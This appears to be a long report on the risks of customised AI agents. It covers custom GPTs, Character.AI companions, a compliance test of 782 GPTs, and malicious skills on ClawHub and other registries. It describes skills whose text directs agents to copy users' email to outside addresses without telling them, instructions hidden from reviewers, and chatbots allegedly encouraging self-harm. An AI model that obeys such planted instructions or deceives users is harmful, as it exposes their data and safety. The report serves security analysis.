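Agents that claim expertise they lack are easy to find, but the problem is hard to measure. The GPTs that Wolfe and Hiniker found in 2024, such as the self-described personal AI lawyer, offered no evidence of knowing more than ordinary ChatGPT. The same complaint has since reached a bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of US state attorneys general wants any sale of Character.AI to deal with chatbots posing as doctors, among other problems.

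A claim of expertise can also persuade people to share things they would otherwise keep private. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT that offered to analyse X-rays for pneumonia. It required users to upload the image, then sent it to an outside server whose privacy policy would not open.

Neither example shows whether the advice was bad. Researchers would need doctors or lawyers to assess the answers, which is why the largest test of custom GPTs described below left out medicine, law and finance. OpenAI's rules prohibited some kinds of medical and legal advice, so an operator could remove such a GPT without judging its quality. Hou and colleagues describe one that disappeared from the store for giving medical advice.

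### Data collection that users don't hear about

Custom GPTs sent data to outside services through their actions. For each action, the publisher listed the fields to send, such as "city" or "email address", and the model filled them in from what the user had typed. Wu and colleagues examined 4,592 actions from 119,274 GPTs collected in May 2024. Only 4.6% of the GPTs had any actions, so most could not leak data this way.

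Among the GPTs with actions, 9.1% (about 0.4% of all the GPTs in the collection) asked for passwords, access keys or similar credentials, which OpenAI forbade. The keys ended up on a stranger's server, but they were often for signing in to another service on the user's behalf, so breaking the rule doesn't prove that a publisher meant to steal anything.

Almost all actions disclosed their data collection poorly. Wu and colleagues used a language model to compare each action's fields with its privacy policy, and found that only 5.8% of actions were consistent for everything they collected. When people checked a sample, about one in seven of the mismatches the model reported were wrong, which is too few to change the overall finding.

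The most worrying case in the study involves a recipe assistant with two actions. One sent the user's ingredients and dietary preferences to a recipe service, as one would expect. The other, an advertising service embedded by the developer, received the whole request, including health details. Actions in the same GPT shared one conversation, and the interface didn't show users which actions were present. One advertising service appeared in 3.5% of all GPTs with actions, so it could have tracked users from one GPT to another.

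Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, studied 5,286 GPTs with actions and sorted 44,102 fields into 83 categories. They classed 35% of the fields as sensitive or identifying. Their definition is broad, since about a third of the fields they classed this way were web addresses or language settings. Another third took free text from the conversation, which could contain anything.

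According to the study, 15% of the GPTs disclosed everything they collected, 43% disclosed part of it and 38% had no usable disclosure. (The software couldn't read the rest.) But 753 of the 792 GPTs in the 15% group sent no personal data and so had nothing to disclose. Of the more than 3,900 GPTs that asked for at least one item of personal data, 39 disclosed everything they collected.

Disclosure was especially poor among payment tools, which matters for a firm like the joinery. Some asked for bank account numbers and invoice details, and GPTs that handled financial data had nearly ten times the odds of having no usable disclosure.

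How many GPTs misuse data depends on how misuse is defined. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) examined 1,568 GPTs with outside services and found that 738 collected conversation content. Software flagged only 18 GPTs as possibly collecting data they plainly did not need, and manual checks confirmed eight. Most of those eight asked for an email address, which was optional in some of them.

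Much of the poor disclosure looks like amateurism. OpenAI required a link to a privacy policy but did not check where it led. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found that the policy could be opened for 92 of 109 outside services, and one of the failures was a placeholder address that nobody had replaced. Carrillo and colleagues counted 142 privacy policy links that led to the Canadian government's website. In Wu and colleagues' collection, nearly 2% of the GPTs with actions contained a sample action from OpenAI's editing page, which their makers had probably left in by mistake.

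One builder in the study by Carrillo and colleagues collected each user's original request in a field whose description asked for names and other sensitive details to be blanked out. The builder evidently expected the model or OpenAI to do this. The researchers set up a server with the same kind of field and typed in some personal information, and the server received the text with nothing removed. But they also found that a weather service received only the location the user had typed, with no hidden data about where the user was.

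### User-made companions

Of the 469 user-written characters on Character.AI that Hou and colleagues flagged, more than half had over 5,000 interactions, and the most popular had almost 32 million.

The reported harms are far more serious than a breach of store policy. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a newly unredacted complaint in which Kentucky's attorney general alleges that characters encouraged users to starve themselves and to self-harm, in conversations from 2025, some of which allegedly involved children. Families have also sued, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Even if these allegations are true, they don't show what customising contributed, because a character's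 author may have written only two lines about a sarcastic classmate, and the harmful replies may have come from the model itself.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with characters. Oberoi, who could not reproduce the alleged behaviour, reports that the company has added further safety measures since the conversations in the complaint. That is mildly encouraging, but a reporter's brief test can easily miss behaviour that emerges after weeks of conversation with a distressed teenager.

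Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, wrote that this would surprise nobody who had followed the company for a while. The characters may outlast the company, because the filing described in Bot Mutiny concerns a possible sale of the product and its user data. The states say Character.AI has an audience of more than 20 million people a month.

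### A test of 782 custom GPTs

Finding out whether customising itself makes a model less safe requires testing customised agents and the plain model on the same requests. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) did this with the GPT Store in *Towards Safer Chatbots*.

They chose three areas that OpenAI's rules covered: the rules banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, and told publishers not to compromise other people's privacy or engage in academic dishonesty. For each area, the researchers searched the store with five keywords, such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". They found 821 GPTs in under 25 minutes. They dropped those that had no description or failed for technical reasons, which left 782.

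GPT-4o then wrote requests to suit each GPT's title and description, and a program entered five of them into each GPT through the ordinary web page. All five asked directly for something the rules might forbid. The researchers had also prepared indirect requests, such as ones framed as fiction, but left them out of the main test after three researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand and agreed hardly more often than chance on the answers to indirect requests.

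GPT-4o also judged the answers, using an expanded version of each rule. The expansion made at least one rule stricter. OpenAI's one-sentence rule covered GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship, but the expanded version also prohibited romantic role-play and sustained affectionate language, so a GPT with another purpose could fail by joining in a romantic role-play once.

A GPT counted as compliant only if all five of its tested answers complied.

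The automated judge had an F1 score of 0.975 against human labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that really are violations) and recall (the share of real violations that the judge flags), so it is high only when both are high. The score is based on only 40 answers, all labelled by one person. The judge's accuracy was also 0.975, so it got one answer wrong, but with so few answers the true error rate could be as high as about 13%.

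These errors add up under the strict definition. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of good answers, a GPT that gave five good answers would fail about 12% of the time. The judge's error rate must have been lower on cybersecurity, where only 7.4% of GPTs failed for any reason.

Overall, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) gave at least one violating answer. The rate was 98.0% for romance and about two-thirds for academic work. Because the rates differ between areas, the overall figure depends on how many GPTs the search happened to find in each one, so it isn't an estimate for the GPT Store as a whole.

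The 58.7% figure is the share of GPTs that broke the rules in at least one of five requests, and the share of answers that broke them could be much lower. If every answer had an independent 16% chance of being a violation, about 58% of GPTs would fail at least one of five requests. The real violations were not spread so evenly, but the example shows how far apart the two shares can be. Rodriguez and colleagues regard their rate as a lower bound, because longer or more cunning conversations would catch more GPTs. That is fair as an estimate of how many GPTs can be made to break a rule, but the rate is weak evidence of how often they do so for ordinary users, who mostly don't ask for violations.

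The failures differed by area. Romantic GPTs acted as the user's partner, and a few advertised similar chatbots on other sites. Academic GPTs wrote whole essays or exam answers. Cybersecurity GPTs mostly failed by giving technical help when the user's purpose was unclear. One GPT refused to help with monitoring software when the request made clear that the person being watched had not consented, but helped when the request didn't mention consent.

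User ratings didn't reflect any of these problems. They clustered between 4.0 and 4.5, and a GPT's popularity had no meaningful link to its compliance. Someone who searches for a girlfriend GPT and gets one is presumably satisfied, even if it breaks the rules.

### The same requests without the customisation

Rodriguez and colleagues managed to repeat the requests for 688 of the GPTs on plain GPT-4, with these results:

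| | GPT-4 passed | GPT-4 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT passed | 292 | 14 |
| Custom GPT failed | 34 | 348 |

The custom GPTs failed in 382 cases and GPT-4 in 362, so customising added 20 failures, or about three percentage points. GPT-4o failed in 364, almost the same as GPT-4. Models vary from one run to the next, so some cases would switch in each direction anyway. But a split as uneven as 34 to 14 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so this small effect is probably real.

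Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that most violations come from the underlying model and that customising tends to amplify them. Their pass-or-fail measure is poorly suited to detecting amplification, because a plain model that commits a violation in one of five requests gets the same mark as a GPT that acts as a devoted partner in all five. Most of the evidence for amplification is in the transcripts. Several romantic GPTs had fixed romantic personas, used much more emotional language and promoted outside services. The plain models did none of this when given comparable requests.

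The comparison is also flawed for the romance rule, which OpenAI wrote for GPTs that people publish. Plain ChatGPT can "fail" by joining in a love scene that a user has asked for, although nobody has published a product dedicated to romance. Some of the 348 shared failures therefore show a model following a user's instructions, which breaks the rule only in a published GPT.

The study doesn't show how many of the 34 extra failures were accidents. Customising could plausibly weaken a model's safeguards by accident. For example, instructions that describe the users as network administrators might lead a model to treat them as having permission to monitor other people's computers. In the researchers' own example of a surprising failure, a popular GPT advertised for searching and summarising documents wrote a complete university essay on request. They attribute this to the model's general tendency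 to write essays when asked, which the publisher's instructions didn't prevent.

These percentages are out of date because OpenAI has since moved custom GPTs from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 equivalents, which the study did not test. OpenAI also plans to retire custom GPTs.

The mechanism will remain after custom GPTs are retired. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* recommends plugins as replacements because they combine reusable instructions with connected apps, the same features that caused the problems described here. The test is also cheap to repeat, since writing the requests and judging the answers for all 782 GPTs cost $10.06. Anyone can measure a plugin's effect by running the same requests with and without it on the current model.

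### Fine-tuning and instructions

Customisers with more skill or money can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Unlike instructions, fine-tuning changes the model's internal weights. A model learns to refuse harmful requests largely through training, so further training can make it less likely to refuse them.

Rodriguez and colleagues review several studies of how customising affects a model's safety. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken safeguards even when the training examples were harmless, and Kumar and colleagues linked it to greater vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. But Huang and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that reduced harmful answers without making the model worse at its task. The effect evidently depends on the examples and the method.

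There is some reason to expect careless fine-tuning to reduce safety more than ordinary instructions do. The three-point difference in the GPT Store doesn't show whether this is true, because nobody could fine-tune a custom GPT and the study had no fine-tuned models to compare. A buyer may not know which kind of customising the publisher used. If the joinery's agent is a remote service, its publisher might have fine-tuned a model on thousands of ordinary invoices, all of which ended in a prepared payment. The training would then have included no examples of stopping, but the listing would look the same as if the publisher had only written instructions.

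### Who should fix it?

Rodriguez and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the model provider. They argue that customisers can hardly build a compliant GPT from a model that breaks the rules even without customisation, so providers should make their models comply with policy before letting others build on them. GPT-4 also failed in 91% of the cases where a custom GPT did, which gives this view some support.

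Carrillo and colleagues point out that the customiser decides which data an action collects, and that models don't filter out sensitive details by default. They want customisers to have better tools and training, and marketplace operators to check privacy policies when someone submits an agent. They also propose letting users see and edit the exact data before it is sent. Wu and colleagues also want the platform to isolate actions so that one can't read data meant for another.

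The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they studied different failures. Improving the model wouldn't make publishers write honest privacy policies, and publishers who write sensible instructions still can't retrain GPT-4 to fix flaws in the model itself.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when both the model and the customiser contribute. Blaming the provider whenever the plain model fails the same request would excuse the maker of a girlfriend GPT, whose intentions are clear from the name. It would also push providers towards models that refuse too much. Plenty of people have good reasons to ask for an essay, and a model can't tell whether it is homework or a speech for a local history society. Rules about what a product is for seem to belong with the operator, who can see the listing. Help with spying on someone or stealing passwords is harmful whoever packages it, so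 the provider is better placed to stop that.

OpenAI was both provider and operator in the GPT Store, which ought to have made misuse easier to deal with. When Rodriguez and colleagues emailed the company their evidence, it replied after five days, expressed interest and asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form, though they had hundreds to report. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone.

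In an open registry such as ClawHub, the operator doesn't supply the model, and the same skill may run on several companies' models, so each party can more easily blame another. Advocates of tougher rules don't want to leave the parties to settle who is responsible. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that chatbot companies should owe their users a legal duty of care. Such a duty might cover a companion character that a company hosts. It would help less with the office manager's €200 rule, which she added to a working agent inside her own firm, where neither the marketplace nor the model provider is likely to see it.

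## How common are malicious listings?

A malicious listing is one whose publisher designed it to steal from its users, spy on them or otherwise work against them. The office manager's €200 rule was a well-meant mistake, so it does not qualify. Most available counts are of skills, which researchers can download in bulk and read.

### What a malicious skill can reach

A web browser runs each page in a sandbox, which stops the page from opening the user's files or reading what other sites have stored. Skills usually have no sandbox, so a script in a skill normally runs with all the rights of the person using the agent. If the joinery's bookkeeper can open a file, the script can too. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates browser extensions as sandboxed and moderately vetted, and skills as unrestricted and barely vetted.

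Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can also act through the accounts the agent is logged in to. If the joinery's agent is signed in to the firm's email, a malicious skill could read suppliers' messages or send new ones from the firm's address. Users typically approve a skill once, when they install it, and may see no further prompt before it does this.

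*Beyond Maliciousness* describes the risk of installing a skill as letting a stranger direct how the agent uses the privileges it already has. The skill adds no new ones. Half of the 6,309 listings in the study could apparently run shell commands, which can do almost anything the user could do at the keyboard, and 13% could reach passwords or access keys. The researchers found 628 listings that combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. That combination could allow data theft, though they observed no leaks, and most skills with these powers are legitimate.

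A malicious skill doesn't need code, because an agent treats the text of a skill as instructions. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill whose text directed the agent to copy messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. An agent might follow that instruction even though a person who read it would refuse.

### ClawHub in February 2026

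Koi, which sells protection against malicious software from marketplaces, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February. It reported that 341 were malicious and that 335 of those appeared to come from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc (Koi, 2026). An OpenClaw agent belonging to Oren Yomtov narrates the report. Yomtov worked on the audit with Koi and validated every finding.

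The skills imitated products people were looking for. They included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 34 trading bots for Polymarket, a prediction market. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's, and 17 claimed to connect an agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar tools. Those 17 are the closest to what the joinery might want, and an agent with that access can read a firm's correspondence.

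People who followed the campaign's setup instructions installed malware. On Macs, it took saved passwords, browser data, Telegram chats, documents and the keys used to log in to other computers, and it could steal from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The Windows version could record keystrokes. Two of the six skills outside the campaign gave an attacker remote control of the computer. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file, including any access keys in it, to an outside address.

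Other security researchers saw the same wave of uploads. OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and 386 more by 2 February, all connected to a control server that also appears in Koi's report. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, judged all 314 skills from one ClawHub publisher to be malicious. These counts overlap heavily, so adding them together would greatly exaggerate the number of malicious skills.

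By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled in two weeks, but the share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7% because the marketplace had grown even faster. Some of the newer malicious skills were disguised as security scanners.

Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal. According to Unit 42, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and a tool called ClawScan after the February reports, and began blocking downloads of those flagged as malicious. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw removed them and banned the accounts involved.

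### Four counts of the same marketplace

The security company Snyk, which sells scanning tools, studied ClawHub in the same few days as Koi and counted far fewer malicious skills. Its paper, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, covers the 3,984 skills hosted there at any time up to 3 February. Snyk's researchers confirmed by hand that 76 of these (1.9%) were malicious, and eight of the 76 were still available when they finished the report on 5 February. At least four skill names appear in both companies' lists.

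The 76 is a minimum because the researchers did not have time to review everything their software flagged. The software found at least one critical security issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%. *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, by the antivirus maker Bitdefender, reports that about 17% of OpenClaw skills showed malicious behaviour in the first week of February.

Estimates published within about a week for one marketplace include 1.9%, 11.9%, 13.4% and 17%. All are meant to count malicious skills except the 13.4%, which counts serious warnings.

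Snyk's publicity blurred the distinction between skills with security issues and malicious skills. The headline of the company's announcement, Snyk (2026), refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads" and to prompt injection (hidden or deceptive instructions to an AI model) in 36% of skills. In the paper, 1,467 is the number of skills with any security issue, including careless handling of passwords. That is 19 times the number of confirmed malicious skills. The paper's detector for prompt injection flagged 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

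### Larger collections

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp, two catalogues that index skills from public code repositories. After they removed duplicates, very short files and non-English skills, 31,132 remained. Their software, which combined fixed rules with a language model, searched the text and code for 14 risky patterns and found at least one in 26.1% of the skills.

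The researchers called these patterns vulnerabilities, a term they used very broadly to cover deliberate theft, careless programming and habits that could become dangerous, such as depending on other software without specifying an exact version. Their detection software could not tell these apart. Among skills for security testing, 67.4% had a vulnerability, largely because tools for testing defences do the same things as tools for attacking them. In 5.2% of all skills, the patterns were severe enough that the researchers said they "strongly suggest malicious intent".

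A month later, Yi Liu, a lead author of that study, and a partly different team applied a stricter test to the same two catalogues. They collected 98,380 skills and used pattern-matching and a language model to flag 4,287 as suspicious. They ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Two researchers then independently examined the 762 whose behaviour called for a closer look and confirmed 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the collection.

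Most of the other 605 were legitimate products, such as password managers and security testing tools. The 157 included a calculator that gave an attacker control of the user's computer and an altered copy of a presentation skill that secretly uploaded the user's files. One publisher was responsible for 85 of them (54.1%), each of which imitated a different brand. The catalogues eventually removed all 157.

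This test missed some attacks because each run lasted at most a minute. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked 413 of the suspicious skills that the test had not confirmed, and judged that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work. If that rate held for all the unconfirmed skills, about 78 more would be malicious, raising the total to 0.24%. The bigger uncertainty is that 93.2% of the sample contained code that never ran in the test. The study doesn't establish how much of that code was harmful, but if all of it were, the total would be about 4%.

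For *Beyond Maliciousness*, researchers ran nearly every listing in their sample in July and August 2026, whether or not it looked suspicious, and relied on AI models to judge threats. They classed 206 of the 6,309 listings as malicious and 132 as suspicious, a combined 5.4%. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly offensive security tools, such as software for breaking into systems. A marketplace might reasonably ban such tools, but they don't deceive the people who install them. Without them, the rate would be roughly 3.6%.

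The researchers read 140 of the supposedly harmless listings in full and found no missed threats, so the miss rate is probably no higher than about 2%. They had not finished checking how many of the flagged listings were false alarms. Three of the five authors work at Metano Labs, which keeps its scoring criteria private. The researchers warn against treating the 5.4% as a rate for either marketplace, because their sample covered only the middle of the market.

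The antivirus company ESET analysed the largest collection, roughly 900,000 skills, and found around 25,000 that were suspicious and more than 3,000 (about 0.3%) that were directly malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). A skill can be risky even if its publisher is honest. For example, ESET describes one in an earlier account that gives an agent a credit card with a spending allowance.

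VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports a much higher share. Of the 35,878 skills submitted to the service, VirusTotal judged 6,637 (18.5%) to be malicious. The figure covers only submitted skills, which is its main weakness because people have more reason to submit a file they already distrust. VirusTotal also has a commercial interest, since it sells private scanning and advises readers to check skills with its service before installing them.

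VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of the malicious skills it examined, because the harmful part was written as ordinary instructions. Some of the harms also differed from those of conventional malware. One skill for looking up health statistics made the agent report zero malaria in Nigeria, whatever the data showed. A few skills were demonstrations with harmless effects, such as opening the calculator.

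### Why the estimates differ

| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour in a test, confirmed by two reviewers | 0.16% | Short tests miss delayed attacks |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000, first half of 2026 | Directly malicious skills | 0.3% | ESET called another 2.8% suspicious |
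| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 from ClawHub, up to 3 February 2026 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 1.9% | Reviewers did not check every flagged skill |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp, December 2025 | High-severity patterns | 5.2% | Carelessness can look like malice |
| *Beyond Maliciousness* | 6,309 from skillsmp and ClawHub, July and August 2026 | Malicious or suspicious, as judged by AI | 5.4% | Includes openly offensive tools |
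| Koi | More than 10,700 from ClawHub, by 16 February 2026 | Malicious skills | 7.7% | Continuing campaign |
| Koi | 2,857 from ClawHub, start of February 2026 | Malicious skills | 11.9% | One campaign supplied 98% of them |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, first week of February 2026 | Malicious behaviour | About 17% | Covers the worst known week |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submissions, published October 2026 | Malicious skills | 18.5% | Not a sample of any marketplace |
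| Liu, Wang and colleagues | The same 31,132 as above | At least one vulnerability | 26.1% | Mostly not a measure of malice |

The measured share of malicious listings depends heavily on the standard of proof. The two studies that Yi Liu co-led covered the same catalogues a month apart. The first found severe patterns in 5.2% of skills, while the second confirmed malicious behaviour in 0.16%, a more than thirtyfold drop. Attacks can't have become that much rarer in a month, so most of the drop must come from the stricter test. The true rate in those catalogues was probably above 0.16%, but 5.2% seems too high because many of the suspicious skills were legitimate tools.

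A single prolific attacker can matter just as much. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to the figures from ESET and from Liu, Chen and colleagues. This suggests that malicious skills normally make up less than 1% of listings, unless someone uploads them by the hundred. The rate can then exceed 10% within days, and an operator can bring it down again by banning a few accounts. The copies still add to the risk for users, because each one can make another search lead to malware.

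Estimates are lower when malicious skills are removed before researchers can collect them. Liu, Wang and colleagues had to exclude 7,353 skills, or 17.3% of those they first found, because the repositories had disappeared. If only a tenth of these were malicious, the study would have missed about 735 malicious skills, compared with the roughly 1,600 remaining skills that had severe patterns. Snyk avoided much of this problem by using historical records, so it could count skills that ClawHub had already deleted.

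Estimates also depend on the marketplace and the date. Koi and Bitdefender examined ClawHub at the height of a campaign. *Beyond Maliciousness* looked at it about six months later, after ClawHub had introduced new checks, and found signs of a threat in 3.6% of the ClawHub listings it sampled. The lower figure is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the checks worked, because the campaign may have moved elsewhere and the studies used different definitions. The paper's estimate for ClawHub was 6.3% before the researchers added 1,500 more listings, so the figure also depends heavily on which skills are in the sample.

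Some published counts can't be converted into rates. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a count from Acronis, another security vendor. Without the number of skills examined, we can't tell what share was malicious.

Security companies benefit when customers worry about malicious skills, and Snyk's headline shows how that can affect their publicity. Their findings can still be sound. Several firms found the ClawHavoc campaign, and ESET's rate is among the lowest.

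If the joinery's owner installed ten skills at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be 1.6% at the lowest rate in the table and about 72% at Koi's first rate. The actual risk depends on how the owner chooses skills. Searching for "Gmail" during a campaign might carry a much higher risk than average, while installing a well-known skill from a known company should carry a much lower one.

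### Installations, victims and losses

Shares of listings count every skill equally, even if nobody installs it. On ClawHub, *Beyond Maliciousness* found signs of a threat in 4.6% of listings in the lowest download band and 2.0% in the highest. Malicious skills there may therefore account for a smaller share of installations than of listings. Skillsmp's listings showed no such pattern across star counts.

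A few malicious skills become popular, or at least appear to. In August 2026 Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, reported a family of malicious skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that these skills had been installed more than 1.7 million times by 2 August. They imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and stole passwords and access keys for cloud services, databases and code repositories. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

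Vercel counts installations rather than people, so someone who installed six skills from the family would add six to the 1.7 million. Several of the skills had nearly 300,000 installations each, which would make sense if people usually installed them as a set. In that case, the whole set was installed closer to 300,000 times, and some of those installations could be the same person using several computers, or automated systems installing it repeatedly.

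Some installations also came before the skills were malicious. The skills were harmless copies when they appeared on 5 July, and the six leading ones already showed 46,600 installations by the time the attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July. Anyone who installed a clean copy and never updated it may have been safe. Later users were not necessarily victims either, because the harmful instructions in the skill's setup guide took effect only if the agent followed them. Zenity says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

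Other malicious skills reached far fewer people. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes one that had nearly 100 installations in early February. It may have done more damage than a harmless copy with thousands of installations, but installation counts don't measure damage.

The evidence of at least one victim is better for another campaign, which began in July and was still spreading in late November. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that attackers published supposedly improved versions of popular coding skills that installed a password stealer on Windows. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the company AIR Security found the malware in 487 public code repositories on 26 November. Most were copies of other repositories, but 20 belonged to real developers, and the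 attacker had altered them using a stolen access token, so somebody had lost control of an account. The token may or may not have come from an infected skill.

There seems to be no reliable total for the money lost to malicious skills. Koi lists what the ClawHavoc malware could steal, including cryptocurrency, but doesn't say how much it stole. Zenity saw its campaign collect credentials in a test environment, which proves that the malware worked but not that anyone used the stolen credentials. The lack of a total is weak evidence that losses are small, because a thief may wait weeks before using a stolen password, and victims may not know how the thief got it. If money left the joinery's account in March, the owner might never connect it with a skill she installed in January.

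Losses can also continue after a marketplace removes a malicious skill. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, removal doesn't delete the skill from the computers of people who already installed it. They have to delete it themselves, and anyone whose agent ran the malware also has to change every password and key it could have reached.

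## How well does screening by marketplaces work?

Screening covers the checks a marketplace operator makes on a listing before or after publishing it. The joinery's owner relies on these checks because nobody at the firm can tell what a script does by reading it. Operators differ widely in how much screening they do. Skills.sh doesn't ask publishers to log in. According to *Context Matters*, the site adds a skill to its catalogue when somebody installs it with its command-line tool.

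### What operators check

OpenAI and Anthropic review plugins before listing them in their public directories. ClawHub lets publishers upload freely and relies mostly on software to catch bad listings, as OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* and *Security Audits* describe.

| | OpenAI's plugin directory | Anthropic's plugin directory | OpenClaw's ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Verified person or business | GitHub account with write access to the code, plus contact details | GitHub account |
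| Automated scans | Listing details, skills and tool servers | Every version, for broken rules and for security | Every release, with several scanners |
| Human review | Before first publication and for changed packages | By default, a reviewer publishes each version and reads any that the scan holds back | Mainly after a report, a serious finding or an appeal |
| Permissions | Only what the plugin needs | Only the data the plugin needs | Publishers declare them, and the audit checks that they fit the stated purpose |
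| Re-checks | Daily for tool servers, and on each new package | On each new version | Daily for all active skills |
| Removal | Plugins that break the rules | Any listing, at any time | Hidden or blocked listings and banned accounts |

ClawHub's daily re-scans began in February, when The Hacker News (2026) reported them. Anthropic's directory policy and OpenAI's guidelines both bar add-ons that transfer money.

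OpenAI's reviewers test both whether a plugin works and whether it follows the rules. A publisher whose plugin uses a tool server must supply a demonstration account, a video, five requests the plugin should handle and three it should refuse. Passing these tests is weak evidence of quality because the publisher writes the requests. Even if someone else chose the five requests at random, an agent that misreads one invoice in ten would read five invoices correctly 59% of the time.

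Anthropic labels remote services, which it calls connectors, to show how closely it has reviewed them. It screens "Community" connectors before listing them but doesn't examine them in depth. For "Verified" connectors, reviewers test each tool. Anthropic warns that even this testing isn't a security audit, and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

In November, Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reported that Anthropic checks add-ons for malware only if a company pays for its Enterprise plan. This is true of skills and plugins that people upload within their own organisation. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* says that scanning is available only on Enterprise plans and doesn't cover MCP servers, skills that were already in use, or organisations with certain data-protection settings. According to Anthropic's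 *Skills for enterprise*, skills uploaded through the Claude API, the interface for developers, aren't scanned either.

But the article overstates the gap, because Anthropic also runs a security scan on every version of every plugin submitted to its public directory. The joinery has a dozen staff, fewer than the 20-seat minimum that Novaknown reports for Enterprise. The scan would cover a plugin that the firm took from the public directory, but not a skill that the bookkeeper found on a forum and uploaded herself.

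### How scanners work and what they miss

Most automated screening uses one or more of three methods: matching known patterns, having a model read the add-on, and running it in isolation.

Pattern matching checks a listing's files for known signs of danger, such as the fingerprint of a virus or a command that downloads and runs a program. VirusTotal, for example, combines the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines. The method is cheap to run and can be very precise when the patterns are specific. It misses attacks that nobody has catalogued, and it has little to match when a harmful instruction is written in ordinary language. For example, an invoice skill with no code could tell the agent to send a copy of every bill to an outside address.

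A language model can read that sentence and assess whether an invoice skill has any reason to do such a thing. ClawHub's main audit works this way, checking whether a skill's powers fit its stated purpose. But many legitimate skills also request passwords, install programs and send data elsewhere, so the model has to infer intent and is often wrong. According to The Hacker News, OpenClaw's maintainers have also warned that cleverly hidden instructions may get past the scan.

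Running the add-on in isolation means installing it on a sealed-off computer, usually with fake files and passwords, and recording what it does. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, call this the most accurate signal but too expensive to use easily across a whole registry. The method also reveals only what happens during the test. For example, the one-minute runs by Liu, Chen and colleagues left some code untested in most skills.

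All three methods work much less well on remote services, because the operator can't see their code.

### How many warnings are false alarms?

*Context Matters* reports that in March 2026, scans on three marketplaces marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The ClawHub figure is far above any estimate of the prevalence of malicious listings, so many of the skills flagged there are probably not malicious.

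Much of the difference between the sites comes from their scanners. When the researchers ran the same Cisco scanner on skills from both sites, it flagged 16.7% of those from ClawHub and 14.0% of those from Skills.sh. The scanners also differed in which skills they flagged. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

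The researchers then checked whether flagged skills still looked suspicious alongside the rest of their project. A skill that runs system commands, for example, may look alarming by itself but make sense inside a well-documented tool for managing servers. They randomly sampled 3,000 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own model-based scanner had rated high-risk, and could download the surrounding code repository for 2,887. A language model compared each of these skills with its repository, and only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

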